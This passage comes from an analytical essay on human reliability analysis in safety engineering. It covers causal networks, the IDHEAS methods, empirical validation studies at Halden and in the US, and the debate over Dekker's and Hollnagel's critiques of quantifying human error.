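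People also compensate for bad conditions. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe anaesthetic teams whose new monitoring equipment made it hard to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians connected cables, labeled channels and arranged the display by hand, and the staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. An analyst could rate the equipment as poor or the screen used during surgery as good, and either rating would leave out the technicians' work that the screen depended on.

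Ratings also fail to record conflicts between goals. Dekker reports in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist* that mechanics could not carry out a third of aircraft maintenance jobs if they followed the formal procedures. Almost all the mechanics used unofficial documents because the official ones did not fit the way they worked. An analyst could rate this as poor compliance, and a manager could respond by enforcing the procedures, which would leave a third of the jobs undone.

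Ratings also leave out what a situation meant to the people in it, which Dekker wants investigators to find out. On Flight 302, the first officer tried the hand wheel for a few seconds and said it wasn't working. Jafarli and Al-Douri classify this as a misdiagnosis because the real problem was the force of the air. But a wheel that a pilot cannot turn does not work for him, so restoring the electric control is a reasonable next step. The label "misdiagnosis" leaves out this reason for the next action.

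Most HRA methods begin with an analysis of the task, so analysts don't work from lists alone. But if the calculation that follows uses only ratings and multipliers, two quite different situations with the same ratings will get the same probability.

### Understaffing that looks like time pressure

A correct multiplier can lead to a useless remedy, as an invented example shows. A plant is short of staff on 20 percent of its shifts. A maintenance task fails with probability 0.01 on a fully staffed shift and 0.05 on an understaffed one. Time pressure occurs on exactly the same shifts as understaffing.

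The plant's analysts record time pressure but not staffing. In 1,000 shifts, they find 10 failures in the 200 hurried shifts and 8 in the other 800, and they conclude that time pressure multiplies the failure rate by five. Managers then extend the deadlines. If time pressure caused the extra failures, the total should fall from 18 to 10.

It stays at 18, because understaffing leads to failures through missed checks. A second technician is supposed to inspect each finished job, and on an understaffed shift there is usually nobody free to do it. Longer deadlines do not supply a second technician. Suppose that staff miss the check on 10 percent of fully staffed shifts and 90 percent of understaffed ones, and that the task fails with probability 0.005 after a check and 0.055 without one. These figures reproduce both failure rates:

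Fully staffed: 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.055 = 0.01

Understaffed: 0.1 × 0.005 + 0.9 × 0.055 = 0.05

Someone who knows about the checks can compare remedies that a list of factors would not suggest:

| Change at the plant | Failures per 1,000 shifts |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Longer deadlines on every shift | 18 |
| Full staffing on every shift | 10 |
| A new routine that halves missed checks on every shift | 11.5 |

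The new routine achieves most of the benefit of full staffing and might cost much less.

Prediction and intervention need different probabilities. The failure rate on shifts that happen to have no time pressure is 0.01. The failure rate after managers remove time pressure from every shift is 0.018. Statisticians write the two as

P(failure | no time pressure) = 0.01

P(failure | do(no time pressure)) = 0.018

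where "do" means that somebody imposes the condition instead of just observing it. More records of the same kind would not help the analysts find the second figure. Understaffing and time pressure never occur separately at this plant, so the records fit either explanation equally well.

Adding staffing to the list, with its own fivefold multiplier, would make the estimate worse, because the analyst would count one cause twice and get 0.25 for these shifts, five times the true rate.

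If the plant only needs to know whether it meets a safety target, the average of 0.018 is correct and nobody needs to know about the checks. The multiplier also predicts well as long as the hurried shifts are the understaffed ones. At another plant, with tight deadlines but a full staff, it would predict an error rate of 0.05 when the true rate is 0.01. Swain and Guttmann considered comparisons between equipment or procedures the safest use, but the objection is most serious there because those comparisons are meant to predict the effect of a change.

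### Complacency and other labels

A factor's name can also restate the problem without explaining it. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that much human factors research relies on such names. Their main example is complacency, which supposedly makes people monitor automation badly because the automation usually works.

Critics object that "complacency" replaces one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into parts that researchers can measure. An investigator may say that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, then cite the missed warning as evidence of complacency. The word also covers many different states. A 2012 paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, found that writers had defined it in relation to boredom, overconfidence, contentment and trust in automation, among other things. A bored operator may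 need more to do, while an overconfident one may need practice with failures, so calling an operator complacent doesn't identify the remedy.

Dekker and Hollnagel also argue that such ideas are hard to falsify. If operators are called complacent when they miss a fault and not complacent when they catch it, no observation can count against the theory. They add that people apply these ideas to situations they were never meant to cover. For instance, someone might use a finding about laboratory volunteers watching an automatic system to explain any accident in which somebody failed to notice something.

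They suggest paying more attention to characteristics of performance and less to inferred states of mind. A researcher could count how often an operator looks at a gauge and compare this with how quickly the reading can change, instead of rating the operator's complacency. The missed checks in the staffing example are one such measure.

In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three other constructs: mental workload, trust in automation, and situation awareness, which is roughly a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They argued that all three are falsifiable, distinct from performance, and measurable through behavior, physiology and people's own reports. The distinction from performance matters because it would remove the circularity. An experimenter can pause a simulated flight, hide the instruments and ask the pilot where the other aircraft are. The pilot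 may answer correctly and still fail later, or answer badly and succeed, so the theory could turn out to be wrong. Complacency, the main example in the 2004 paper, is not one of the three.

Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, consider the 2004 critique thoroughly debunked. They cite Endsley's own meta-analysis of 243 studies. Of the studies that used objective measures of situation awareness, 89 percent found that the measures predicted performance. The mean correlation was 0.46, so situation awareness would account for about a fifth of the variation in performance. Bakdash and colleagues, however, concluded from a separate meta-analysis that such measures do not correlate well with performance. They have also argued that selecting results by statistical significance exaggerates effects, since a small study of a weak effect reaches significance only when chance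 makes the effect look large.

Endsley and Sasangohar reply that Bakdash and colleagues ignored which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance. Their objection is reasonable, because knowing where other aircraft are should not help a pilot manage fuel. But researchers need to specify these links before they see the results. If they can explain away each weak correlation afterwards, the theory is again open to the charge that it is hard to falsify.

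Even a correlation of 0.46 shows only that the construct predicts performance, just as time pressure predicted failures at the invented plant. Fatigue may make pilots both less aware of the traffic and less accurate in their flying. A better traffic display might then improve their awareness without improving their flying.

Another defence treats situation awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. *Broken components versus broken systems* makes this argument in reply to a later paper by Dekker, and accepts that he would be right if situation awareness were a component that breaks inside one person. This view fits Fort Calhoun rather well, since the technical advisor knew that the pressure readings conflicted while the operator at the panel trusted his gauge. It is more useful to ask why the information did not reach the operator than to ask which of them lost awareness.

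The critique is strongest against labels that investigators assign once they know the outcome, and much weaker against quantities that experimenters measure beforehand. HRA ratings fall between the two, because analysts usually assign them before any accident, which makes hindsight less of a problem, but seldom measure anything. An analyst who rates attention as "degraded" has not shown that it was, or that better attention would have helped.

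### Drawing the causes as a network

If a list of performance factors omits causes, one remedy is to model them. HRA researchers often do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of values of its direct causes.

A network for the invented plant would have four nodes, with arrows from staffing to time pressure, from staffing to missed checks, and from missed checks to failure. With the probabilities above, an analyst can use it to calculate the overall failure rate of 0.018. The analyst can also work backwards from a failure to find the probability that the shift was understaffed, which is 10 ÷ 18, or about 56 percent. To assess longer deadlines, the analyst sets time pressure to "none" and removes the arrow leading into it. No path runs from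 time pressure to failure, so the rate stays at 0.018.

Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, built three networks of this kind at the University of Maryland. They extend Phoenix, the method from Ekanem's 2013 dissertation, and cover gathering information, making decisions and carrying out actions. Each has four layers:

- Performance-shaping factors, such as staffing, training, task complexity and the quality of the displays, can influence one another.
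- Failure mechanisms are the psychological or physical processes through which the factors act. The network for gathering information has five: attention, bias, prioritization, procedure error and team coordination.
- Crew failure modes are the forms a failure can take. The same network has nine, including a reading error, a key alarm that nobody responds to, and data that the crew discounts.
- The crew's function, such as gathering the information it needs, fails if at least one of these failure modes occurs.

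Understaffing can lead to errors through more than one path in this network. It increases each operator's load, causing stress and then fatigue, which weaken attention and make a reading error more likely. It also weakens coordination, so people may pass on the wrong data. A plant that cannot hire more staff could still address one of these paths, for example by requiring operators to repeat important readings back to each other. Levine considers such targeted remedies a main reason for modeling causes.

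Levine based each link on psychological research or on the definitions of the variables. Time load, for instance, is by definition part of total load. The research includes Endsley's work on situation awareness, so the dispute over such constructs also affects the evidence for the network. Attention and bias are the sort of inferred mental states that Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to rely on less. An arrow from "attention" to "reading error" explains little unless researchers can measure attention separately from the errors. Levine acknowledged that one mechanism, team coordination, may not always be directly observable.

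Bayesian networks represent common causes and intermediate steps far better than a list does, but they have more difficulty with feedback because their arrows cannot form a loop. In a control room, a missed alarm can lead to more alarms, which increase the workload and cause the crew to miss still more. An analyst can represent this by copying the network for each minute of the event and linking the copies, but that requires many more probabilities.

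The networks also capture little of what a situation meant to the crew. Levine's decision network includes the operators' mental model of the plant, which an analyst can set to "degraded". The operators at Three Mile Island wrongly believed the system held too much water. If they had wrongly believed it held too little, their mental model would have been just as degraded, but they would probably have added water. To predict what a crew will do, an analyst needs to know what the crew believes, and ATHEANA's search for misleading contexts is a better way to find that out.

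Simulation is another way to represent feedback. *TEAM-SimHRA* uses language models to simulate the crew members, who read each other's messages and react to the changing state of the plant. In its version of Three Mile Island, the crew took 134.8 minutes to reach the right decision, compared with 138 in the accident. However, a moderator program watched for recoveries that were implausible given the history and secretly gave the simulated operators corrective guidance, and the whole run covered only about 150 minutes. A crew steered away from an early recovery will naturally recover late, so the result does not show that the method could predict the course of an accident whose outcome is unknown.

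Dekker would probably not accept a better causal model as an answer. In *Accidents Are Normal*, he calls the search for the cause of an accident illusory and warns that causal models easily oversimplify. He argues that accidents come from normal work under limited resources, even when nothing is broken. But a causal network can describe such accidents too, because its nodes can include ordinary workloads and shortcuts. Dekker himself makes a causal claim when he says that mechanics use unofficial documents because the official ones do not suit the work. Without such a claim, he would have no reason to expect better manuals to help.

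### Base rates inside the network

Levine's largest source of observations for the probabilities was SACADA, the NRC's database of crew performance in training simulators. Levine also used expert estimates and IDHEAS-DATA, the NRC's collection of error rates from published studies. Where these sources had gaps, Levine borrowed from older methods, including multipliers from SPAR-H.

The networks therefore still contain base rates and multipliers. In Jafarli and Al-Douri's analysis of Flight 302, which uses Levine's values, the probability that a pilot operates the control column incorrectly starts at 0.00029. High stress and degraded attention raise it to 0.0008, a factor of about 2.8. The base value is conditional on none of the listed factors being degraded, so Hollnagel's objection to an intrinsic tendency does not apply to it. The network's advantage over a list is its links, but its probabilities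 can be as uncertain as those in the methods it is meant to improve on.

Levine validated the networks in several ways, including discussing their structure with experts and comparing it with accounts of real events from the ATHEANA reports. For example, the network had paths leading to two of the crew's failures at Three Mile Island, discounting data and attending to the wrong data. This comparison is a fairly easy test to pass, because a network with dozens of factors and nine failure modes will contain some path that fits almost any accident. A harder test would be to look for events that followed paths the network rules out.

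Levine also compared calculated probabilities with operating experience from German nuclear plants, and with simulator results for five human failure events in an American study that had tested other HRA methods. These comparisons are more demanding because they could have shown that the probabilities were clearly wrong, but they are still a limited check on the links. At the invented plant, a network in which time pressure caused the missed checks would give the same failure rate for every kind of shift as the correct network. Their predictions would differ only after somebody changed the deadlines or the staffing.

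Flight 302 is an even weaker test. Jafarli and Al-Douri calculated low failure probabilities for holding the control column and for cutting the power to the stabilizer, and they found this reasonable because the crew had succeeded at both. But they had chosen the state of each factor after reading the accident reports, and one flight is not enough to tell whether a probability of 0.0008 is correct. They also calculated the failure probability of each of five tasks separately, using only that task's possible failures. A model of the crash would need to carry the airspeed from one task to another, because leaving the autothrottle on raised the airspeed, which made the trim wheel so hard to turn later.

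### Failure modes in IDHEAS

The NRC chose a structure between a list and a full network. Its commissioners had asked for a single HRA method, or for guidance on which method to use when, and the staff responded with the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes a version for control room crews responding to a fault while the reactor is running. An analyst identifies the ways the crew could fail at a task, such as dismissing critical data or misinterpreting a procedure. The method has fifteen decision trees, each of which branches on the conditions that matter for one failure mode. Each path through a tree ends in a probability estimated by a panel of experts.

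This captures how a condition can affect one kind of failure without affecting another, which a general multiplier misses. For example, an ambiguous procedure may cause a crew to choose the wrong step without making anyone misread a gauge. The trees also let the experts judge combinations of conditions. But the final probabilities still depend on expert judgement, as they do in ATHEANA.

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, covers a wider range of situations, including work outside the control room. It divides human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and treats failure in any of these as a cognitive failure mode. Analysts describe the context with 20 performance-shaping factors. Three of them (scenario familiarity, information reliability and task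 complexity) supply base error probabilities, and the other 17 have weights that adjust those probabilities. The structure is more psychological than THERP's, but analysts still adjust a base probability, as in THERP.

IDHEAS-ECA treats time more carefully than a simple list would. The analyst calculates one probability that the crew runs out of time, by comparing how long the action takes with how long the crew has, and another that a cognitive failure occurs even with enough time. Suppose that on an understaffed shift at the invented plant, the probability of running out of time is 0.002 and the missed checks add another 0.05, for a total of about 0.052. Longer deadlines could remove the 0.002 but not the 0.05, and the analyst could see this before anyone changed the deadlines.

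Time pressure and staffing are both among the weighted factors. An analyst who rated both as poor could count one cause twice, because the method treats them as separate inputs. Levine's networks address this with arrows between factors. IDHEAS-ECA is simpler to use and needs fewer assumptions about how the factors affect one another.

### How much data the links need

Levine estimates that a complete dataset would need about 10,000 observations or more, because crews fail at each function only about once in 100 attempts. That would yield around 100 failures, which is enough to estimate an average rate but too few for a network. In Levine's network, four mechanisms can lead directly to a missed alarm: attention, bias, prioritization and coordination. If each is either normal or degraded, there are 16 combinations. Suppose each is degraded 10 percent of the time, independently of the others.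 All four would then be degraded in only about one of the 10,000 observations, which is too few to estimate a failure rate for that combination.

Researchers can reduce the number of probabilities by assuming how the causes combine. Phoenix uses a formula called a leaky noisy-OR, in which each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the failure:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

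The leak is the probability of failure when none of the listed causes is present. With a leak of 0.001, a 0.02 chance that poor attention causes a missed alarm and a 0.03 chance that bias does, the probability of a missed alarm when both are present is 1 − 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.05. For four causes, the formula needs five numbers instead of 16, and unlike a product of multipliers, it cannot give a result above 1. But it needs fewer numbers because it assumes that each cause acts independently, which is the same kind of assumption that critics of multipliers had complained about.

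Earlier networks often relied on experts for both the links and the probabilities. Levine criticises this practice, partly because many researchers did not document how they questioned the experts. Such guesses can look more like findings in a diagram than as a single estimate. When the data are too sparse to check a link, a short network with a few well-tested steps may be more trustworthy than a realistic one with dozens of steps.

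Knowing the causal structure can also reduce how much data a study needs. Suppose researchers at the invented plant use a simulator to separate the effects of short staffing and tight deadlines, assigning some crews to short-staffed shifts with generous deadlines. They would need about 280 runs with full staffing and 280 with short staffing to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in failures from 0.01 to 0.05. A rise in missed checks from 10 to 90 percent would be obvious after about ten runs of each. The researchers would still have to estimate how much a missed check raises the failure rate, but ordinary maintenance records from every shift could help them do so.

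The same approach could work for some mistaken beliefs. Experimenters could show two groups of crews the misleading level reading from Three Mile Island and give one group an additional display of the water in the reactor vessel. They could then pause the simulation and ask each crew whether the system held too much water or too little. A few dozen answers might show whether the display corrects the belief, even if very few crews went on to shut off the injection. The experimenters would have to know in advance which belief to ask about, and that may be the hardest part to foresee in an accident that no plant has yet had.

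## Whether safety analysis should keep the numbers

ATHEANA, IDHEAS and even Levine's causal networks rely partly on expert guesses, and some critics conclude that analysts should stop producing human error probabilities. But analysts should give up a poor estimate only if people would make better decisions without it, so the critics' alternatives deserve as much scrutiny as the numbers.

### What the critics would do instead

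One alternative is a procedure for accident investigators. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, sets out five steps for working out why an action made sense to the person who took it:

1. Describe what happened in the terms that the people involved would use, avoiding psychological labels.
2. Divide a long sequence of events into episodes.
3. Establish how the process was changing in each episode, and what information about it was available.
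4. Work out what the people were trying to do, what they knew and where they were looking, and so which of the available information they could have noticed.
5. Describe the events again in psychological terms, linking each term to the evidence for it.

The order matters because investigators who know the outcome tend to find a theme and then collect evidence for it. American Airlines Flight 965 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, and the official investigators blamed several of the crew's errors on haste. Their evidence included the first officer's remark that the crew would "have to scramble to get down" if they accepted a different runway, and the captain's request ten minutes earlier to keep the speed up. Dekker objects that the investigators picked such fragments out of more than half an hour of flying, although each had its own context and may have been unrelated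 to the others. The aircraft's manufacturer listed the displays that would have shown the crew that the plane was turning. Dekker answers that information can be physically available without being noticeable to pilots with several other things to do.

Someone who follows these steps will probably learn more about Cali than someone who records "time pressure" as a performance-shaping factor. But the procedure can only be used after an accident, and it does not show which of two future accidents is more likely. It may also be unreliable. Dekker wants investigators to leave a trail that others can check, but he does not report whether two investigators who follow the five steps reach the same account. Hollnagel and Amalberti rejected error counts partly because their observers disagreed, so it is fair to apply the same test to Dekker's steps.

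Hollnagel's alternative, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), can be used where no accident has happened. The analyst describes the functions that make up everyday work, how each varies in timing and precision, and how variation in one affects the others, to find where ordinary variations could reinforce each other. At the invented plant with too few staff, an analyst would study how technicians fit the second check into a busy shift, including the many shifts on which nothing fails. This avoids the bias of accident files, which leave out the successes. However, the analyst may find dozens of ways variations could combine. Choosing which to deal with first requires at least an informal estimate of the probability that each combination occurs and the probability that it ends badly.

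Critics also argue that safety figures do harm. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, review evidence that low numbers of reported incidents can make an organisation feel invulnerable. Eleven people died in the 2010 blowout at BP's Macondo well after six years of supposedly incident-free work. In Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991, lower incident rates went with higher death rates (a correlation of −0.82). Researchers have found a similar pattern among airlines. People whose bonuses depend on low injury figures also have a reason not to report injuries.

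This is good evidence against rewarding people for low injury counts. It is much weaker evidence against human error probabilities. Dekker and Pitzer mention "the probability calculation" only in passing, alongside audits and safety cases, as paperwork that can create an illusion of control. A worker can hide a cut hand to protect a bonus, but human error probabilities don't come from workers' reports. The nearest equivalent would be an analyst choosing a multiplier of 2 instead of 5 so that a plant meets its safety target. An independent reviewer can challenge that choice because the multiplier is written down. The Finnish finding also relies on statistics, since researchers could discover that incident counts were misleading only by comparing them with death counts.

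French and colleagues warn that designers, managers and regulators trust risk models and their numbers too much. They describe a leak that staff discovered in 2005 at the THORP reprocessing plant in Sellafield, England. Signs of a problem had been available for months, but people ignored or dismissed them because they assumed the system was free of errors. A very low calculated probability could encourage that assumption, although people can also be overconfident without calculating anything.

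### What happens when a model leaves people out

Because a risk model multiplies probabilities along a path, leaving out a human action has the same effect as giving it a value. The operators' failure probability is in effect zero if the model has no branch for their failure, and one if it gives them no credit for acting.

Suppose a plant can either have operators open a cooling valve by hand or install an automatic valve that fails on 2 demands in 1,000. The analysts know little about the operators and can only put their failure rate somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Even at the low end of that range, the operators fail five times as often as the automatic valve, but a model that left out their failures would have made the manual option look better. If the automatic valve failed on 3 demands in 100 instead, the range would not show which option was more reliable, and the analysts would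 know that crews needed to be tested in a simulator first. A critic could choose the automatic valve without any calculation, but would still be assuming that operators are less reliable.

Swain took a similar position in his 1990 response to criticism of HRA. He listed scarce data, little proof of accuracy and a lack of psychological realism among its weaknesses, but still considered it a necessary part of risk assessment. Dougherty criticized the existing methods more harshly, but he also warned against discarding quantification too early. His dispute with ATHEANA's developers shows one benefit of numbers. Because both sides had written out each probability, readers could trace the 600-fold difference between their estimates to the chance each side gave crews of correcting their mistakes. Readers could not have done this if one side had called the risk "moderate" and the other "low".

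French and colleagues distinguish two ways of using HRA. In formative uses, an organisation identifies likely human failures and ranks them roughly, in order to improve a design or its own working practices. In summative uses, someone relies on the final probability, for example to license a plant or to choose which of several systems to buy. They think that HRA achieves most through formative uses and that quantitative HRA is too poor for summative ones. They point out that some systems need an overall failure rate below 1 in 10 million, while only a foolhardy manager would claim to predict people's behaviour even 95 percent of the time.

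The defence of rough numbers therefore depends on the assumption that analysts can rank the probabilities correctly even when they cannot estimate them accurately. Researchers can test this assumption.

### Thirty assessors and thirty errors

*Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015), a review of HRA methods by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, distinguishes two qualities that a test could measure. A method has empirical validity if its estimates agree with other data on human reliability, and reliability if it produces consistent results. A method can be reliable without being valid, since analysts can agree on a wrong figure.

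Barry Kirwan tested the validity of three methods in the 1990s: THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a quicker method from the British nuclear industry. Thirty British assessors, ten for each method, each estimated the probabilities of 30 errors. Kirwan knew the actual rates from existing data, but the assessors did not. About 72 percent of all estimates fell within a factor of ten of the actual rate, and none of the methods clearly outperformed the others.

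Coming within a factor of ten of the actual rate is a lenient standard, since an assessor who answered 0.01 to every question would meet it for every error with an actual rate between 0.001 and 0.1. Kirwan's better evidence is that the estimates of 23 of the 30 assessors correlated significantly with the actual rates, which nobody could achieve by repeating one answer. The other seven assessors' estimates did not, so a plant that hires a single assessor could get one who ranks errors poorly. The test also had to use errors common enough to have measured rates, and most errors in reactor emergencies are too rare for that.

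### Fourteen crews at Halden

Researchers can use a simulator to test predictions about emergencies. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports the first major comparison between HRA predictions and the performance of working crews in simulated reactor accidents. Fourteen crews of licensed operators took part at the Halden Reactor Project's simulator in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used detailed descriptions of the scenarios to produce 14 sets of predictions for 15 human failure events. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

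Some of the accidents began with a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets reactor coolant leak into the steam system. For each event in these scenarios, the teams' estimates typically differed by a factor of about 100, even after the organisers set aside the highest and the lowest. One team might give a failure probability of 0.003 and another 0.3. In scenarios with a loss of feedwater, the spread was closer to a factor of ten. The analysts may have improved because they saw how the crews handled the broken tube before they made their predictions for the loss of feedwater.

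The results strongly support the critics of nominal rates, who argue that context matters. In one task, crews had to identify and isolate a damaged steam generator before a deadline. In the simpler version, 1 of 14 crews missed the deadline. In the harder version, a steam pipe also broke and the radiation readings that normally reveal a leaking generator were missing, and 7 of the same 14 crews missed the deadline. This evidence consists of two conditional failure rates, so abandoning quantification would mean losing the clearest measure of how much the context mattered.

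Many teams seriously underestimated the hardest tasks. A team from the National Autonomous University of Mexico used ASEP, a shortened version of THERP, with these results:

| What the crew had to do | Crews that failed | The team's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a leaking relief valve within five minutes of closing it | 7 of 7 | 0.025 |
| Lower the reactor pressure quickly, with a pump fault | 2 of 14 | 0.025 |
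| Lower the reactor pressure quickly, without the fault | 1 of 14 | 0.004 |
| Start emergency cooling after missing the first deadline | 0 of 7 | 0.312 |

The team estimated that crews were about twelve times as likely to fail the task that nobody failed as the task that everybody failed. The NRC traced the low figures to an assumption that a crew has finished diagnosing the problem once it enters the right procedure. The team therefore left out the chance of a wrong diagnosis for the first three tasks but included it for the fourth. ASEP's developer had justified the method's simplicity by claiming that its estimates would generally be too high. No method at Halden was consistently cautious, so regulators should be careful when using simple methods to decide which human actions they can safely ignore.

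Taken together, the teams' estimates ranked the four hardest tasks after a broken tube correctly but hardly distinguished among the five easier ones. Individual teams often got the order wrong. The defence of rough ranking therefore holds fairly well for large differences and for several teams' combined estimates, but not for small differences or a single team's estimates. Averaging should cancel some of the errors, since the methods that gave the highest and lowest estimates varied from task to task. It would not correct the low estimates for the hardest tasks, because many teams made the same mistake.

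Teams that looked for specific ways a crew could fail, including those using ATHEANA and MERMOS, generally gave richer accounts of what might happen, and these often matched what the crews did. Their probabilities were not necessarily more accurate. This supports using such methods to find dangerous contexts, but it also confirms that describing a context well is not enough to produce an accurate failure rate.

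Another team using ASEP had estimated a failure probability of 0.02 for a task that half the crews failed, and 14 crews are enough to discredit that estimate. They are too few to check low probabilities, however. The NRC calculated that if all 14 crews succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13, so almost any low estimate would be consistent with the result. The experimenters had also left one operator out of each crew and set strict deadlines. All 14 crews eventually found the damaged steam generator, including the 7 counted as failures for missing the deadline. The failure rates are therefore useful for comparing the analysts' predictions, but a plant should not copy them into its own risk model.

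### Ten crews with the same false gauges

One of the loss-of-feedwater scenarios shows how differently crews can handle the same emergency. Crews were supposed to start feed and bleed, the drastic cooling method that the Davis-Besse supervisor had put off, when the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 percent. But two of the three level gauges were faulty, so the readings would never meet this condition. The procedure also required crews to try to restore water with another set of pumps, which the experimenters had made impossible. Crews practised this kind of emergency only once every six years, and normally with working gauges.

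Because of simulator problems, the NRC could analyse only ten crews. Three started feed and bleed before the steam generators ran dry, and seven did not:

| How the crew handled the emergency | Crews | When they started feed and bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out that the gauges were wrong | 1 | In time, with 3 percent of the level left |
| Unintentionally raised the reactor pressure, which was another reason to start | 2 | In time |
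| Suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore water | 2 | 4 and 7 minutes late |
| Read the current levels without displaying their trends | 3 | 6, 9 and 17 minutes late |
| Displayed the trends but did not stop to analyse them | 2 | 15 and 24 minutes late |

The failure rate of 0.7 is correct by the experimenters' definition, but only one crew in ten succeeded by recognising the fault. At a plant where the pressure did not rise in this way, the rate might have been 0.9. An analyst who wants to apply the figure elsewhere therefore has to know why the crews acted as they did, which Dekker's procedure is meant to establish. His distinction between available and noticeable information also fits the last two crews well, because the trends were on their screens but restoring water absorbed their attention.

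Success was also a poor guide to how well a crew had worked. Of the three successful crews, the experimenters gave the lowest rating to the one that recognised the gauges were false, because it waited too long to act on what it knew. It had enough time only because it had been slow to lower the pressure in the steam generators, which made them run dry later.

Most HRA methods would represent these ten crews by one typical crew. ATHEANA and MERMOS let analysts consider crews that take different paths, and other methods could average over ways of working just as they can over contexts. But a plant can seldom observe enough crews to be confident how common each way of working is.

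All seven late crews started feed and bleed before the core would have been damaged, one with only a minute to spare. By then, the false gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault more obvious. Most of the analysts had assumed that a crew that failed once would be more likely to fail again, and their estimates for the second deadline were too pessimistic. This supports Dougherty's complaint that analysts neglect what helps crews recover, but it does not confirm the very low probabilities he calculated. Even if each crew had a 15 percent chance of missing the second deadline, all seven would meet it about a third of the time.

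### Different teams, same method

At Halden, almost every team used a different method, so the NRC could not tell whether a poor estimate came from the method or from the people using it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a second comparison that separates the two more clearly. Nine teams predicted five human failure events in three scenarios, using four methods with two or three teams per method. Unlike the teams at Halden, they visited the plant, interviewed its trainers and watched a crew in a training exercise. Four crews from the plant then ran the scenarios in its simulator, but one crew could not finish one scenario, and one of the five events produced no crew data.

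The teams' estimates still differed significantly, but less than at Halden. In most cases they were lower for easier tasks, as they should be. The two teams using ASEP agreed with each other somewhat better than the two using SPAR-H. Some of the analysts had also taken part in the Halden comparison and may have learned from it. The plant visits probably helped too, although they introduced new differences because teams formed different impressions in interviews.

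Forester and colleagues found teams with similar totals that disagreed about how much of the risk came from diagnosing the problem and how much from carrying out the response. For example, two teams might both estimate a failure probability of 0.05, with one attributing 0.04 to diagnosis and 0.01 to execution, and the other doing the reverse. A plant would improve its displays if it followed the first team and its controls if it followed the second. A regulator who only wants the total might not notice the difference, but it is a serious problem for the formative uses that French and colleagues recommend.

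The crews varied about as much as those at Halden, but four crews are too few to check most of the probabilities. If half of all crews would fail a task, all four would still succeed about 6 percent of the time. The small sample matters less for comparing analysts, which was a major aim of the study. The evidence is fairly clear that the estimate still depends on the analyst even when the method is specified.

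### Testing the new view

Hollnagel uses "Safety-I" for the usual approach to safety, which concentrates on preventing things from going wrong, and "Safety-II" for one that concentrates on how everyday work goes right. Nancy Leveson, who studies safety engineering at MIT, replies in *Safety III* (2020) that Safety-I is a straw man and that Safety-II would be "a giant step backward". She objects that Hollnagel attributes beliefs to engineers with almost no examples or citations. He writes, for instance, that accident analysis and risk assessment assume designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. In 40 years, Leveson has never met an engineer who believed this, and anyone who did would expect no risk and so have nothing to assess.

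That reply is convincing, but another of Leveson's objections is not. She demands evidence for Hollnagel's statement that engineers see people as system components whose failures they can describe in the same way as equipment failures. Many engineers may think differently, but Swain and Guttmann did treat the operator as a system component. Hollnagel's description is therefore fairly accurate about early HRA, though unfair to safety engineering as a whole.

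Leveson also complains that Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking established practices and then recommends keeping them alongside Safety-II. If so, his book gives little support to anyone who wants to stop quantifying. But she isn't defending human error probabilities either. She regards safety as a property of the whole system, distinct from the reliability of its parts, and wants designers to build it in instead of depending on operators to adapt. She believes Safety-II would lead to unnecessary accidents, but that prediction needs evidence too.

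Read and colleagues' 2021 review concluded that research on human error had been useful but that the field should move from individual errors to the failures of whole systems. An analyst can accept this and still want probabilities, since whole systems also fail at some rate. Jean-Christophe Le Coze's *The "new view" of human error* (2022) discusses the new view's ambiguities as well as its successes. An ambiguity in Dekker's 2002 paper makes the new view hard to test. The advice to ask why an action made sense is a rule for investigators, so it can be judged by its usefulness but cannot be false. Dekker also states that what people do makes sense to them because "it has to, otherwise they would not do it", which no action could disprove. But his claim that safety improves when organisations understand and change the connections between errors and people's tools, tasks and surroundings can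 be tested.

A simulator experiment could test that claim. One team of investigators would use Dekker's five steps to study crews that start feed and bleed too late, and might recommend a display that warns of contradictory level gauges. A second team would recommend a remedy that Dekker associates with the old view, such as stricter discipline over following the procedure. The experimenters would then randomly assign new crews to one of the two remedies. If the display reduced late starts from 70 to 30 percent and discipline left them at 70, about 25 crews per remedy would probably be enough to detect the difference. The opposite result would count against the new view, at least for this kind of failure. Defenders could reply that stricter discipline also changes the crews' surroundings, so both teams would have to agree before the experiment which remedy should work under each view.

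## An earlier dispute over failure probabilities for software

In the 1990s, as digital controls replaced analog ones in nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems, risk analysts had much the same argument about computer programs. They disagreed about whether a program could have a failure probability in the way that a pump does. Programs show the role of context more clearly than people do, because a tester can return a program to an earlier state and give it the same input again, which is impossible with a control room crew.

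### Why a deterministic program can have a failure rate

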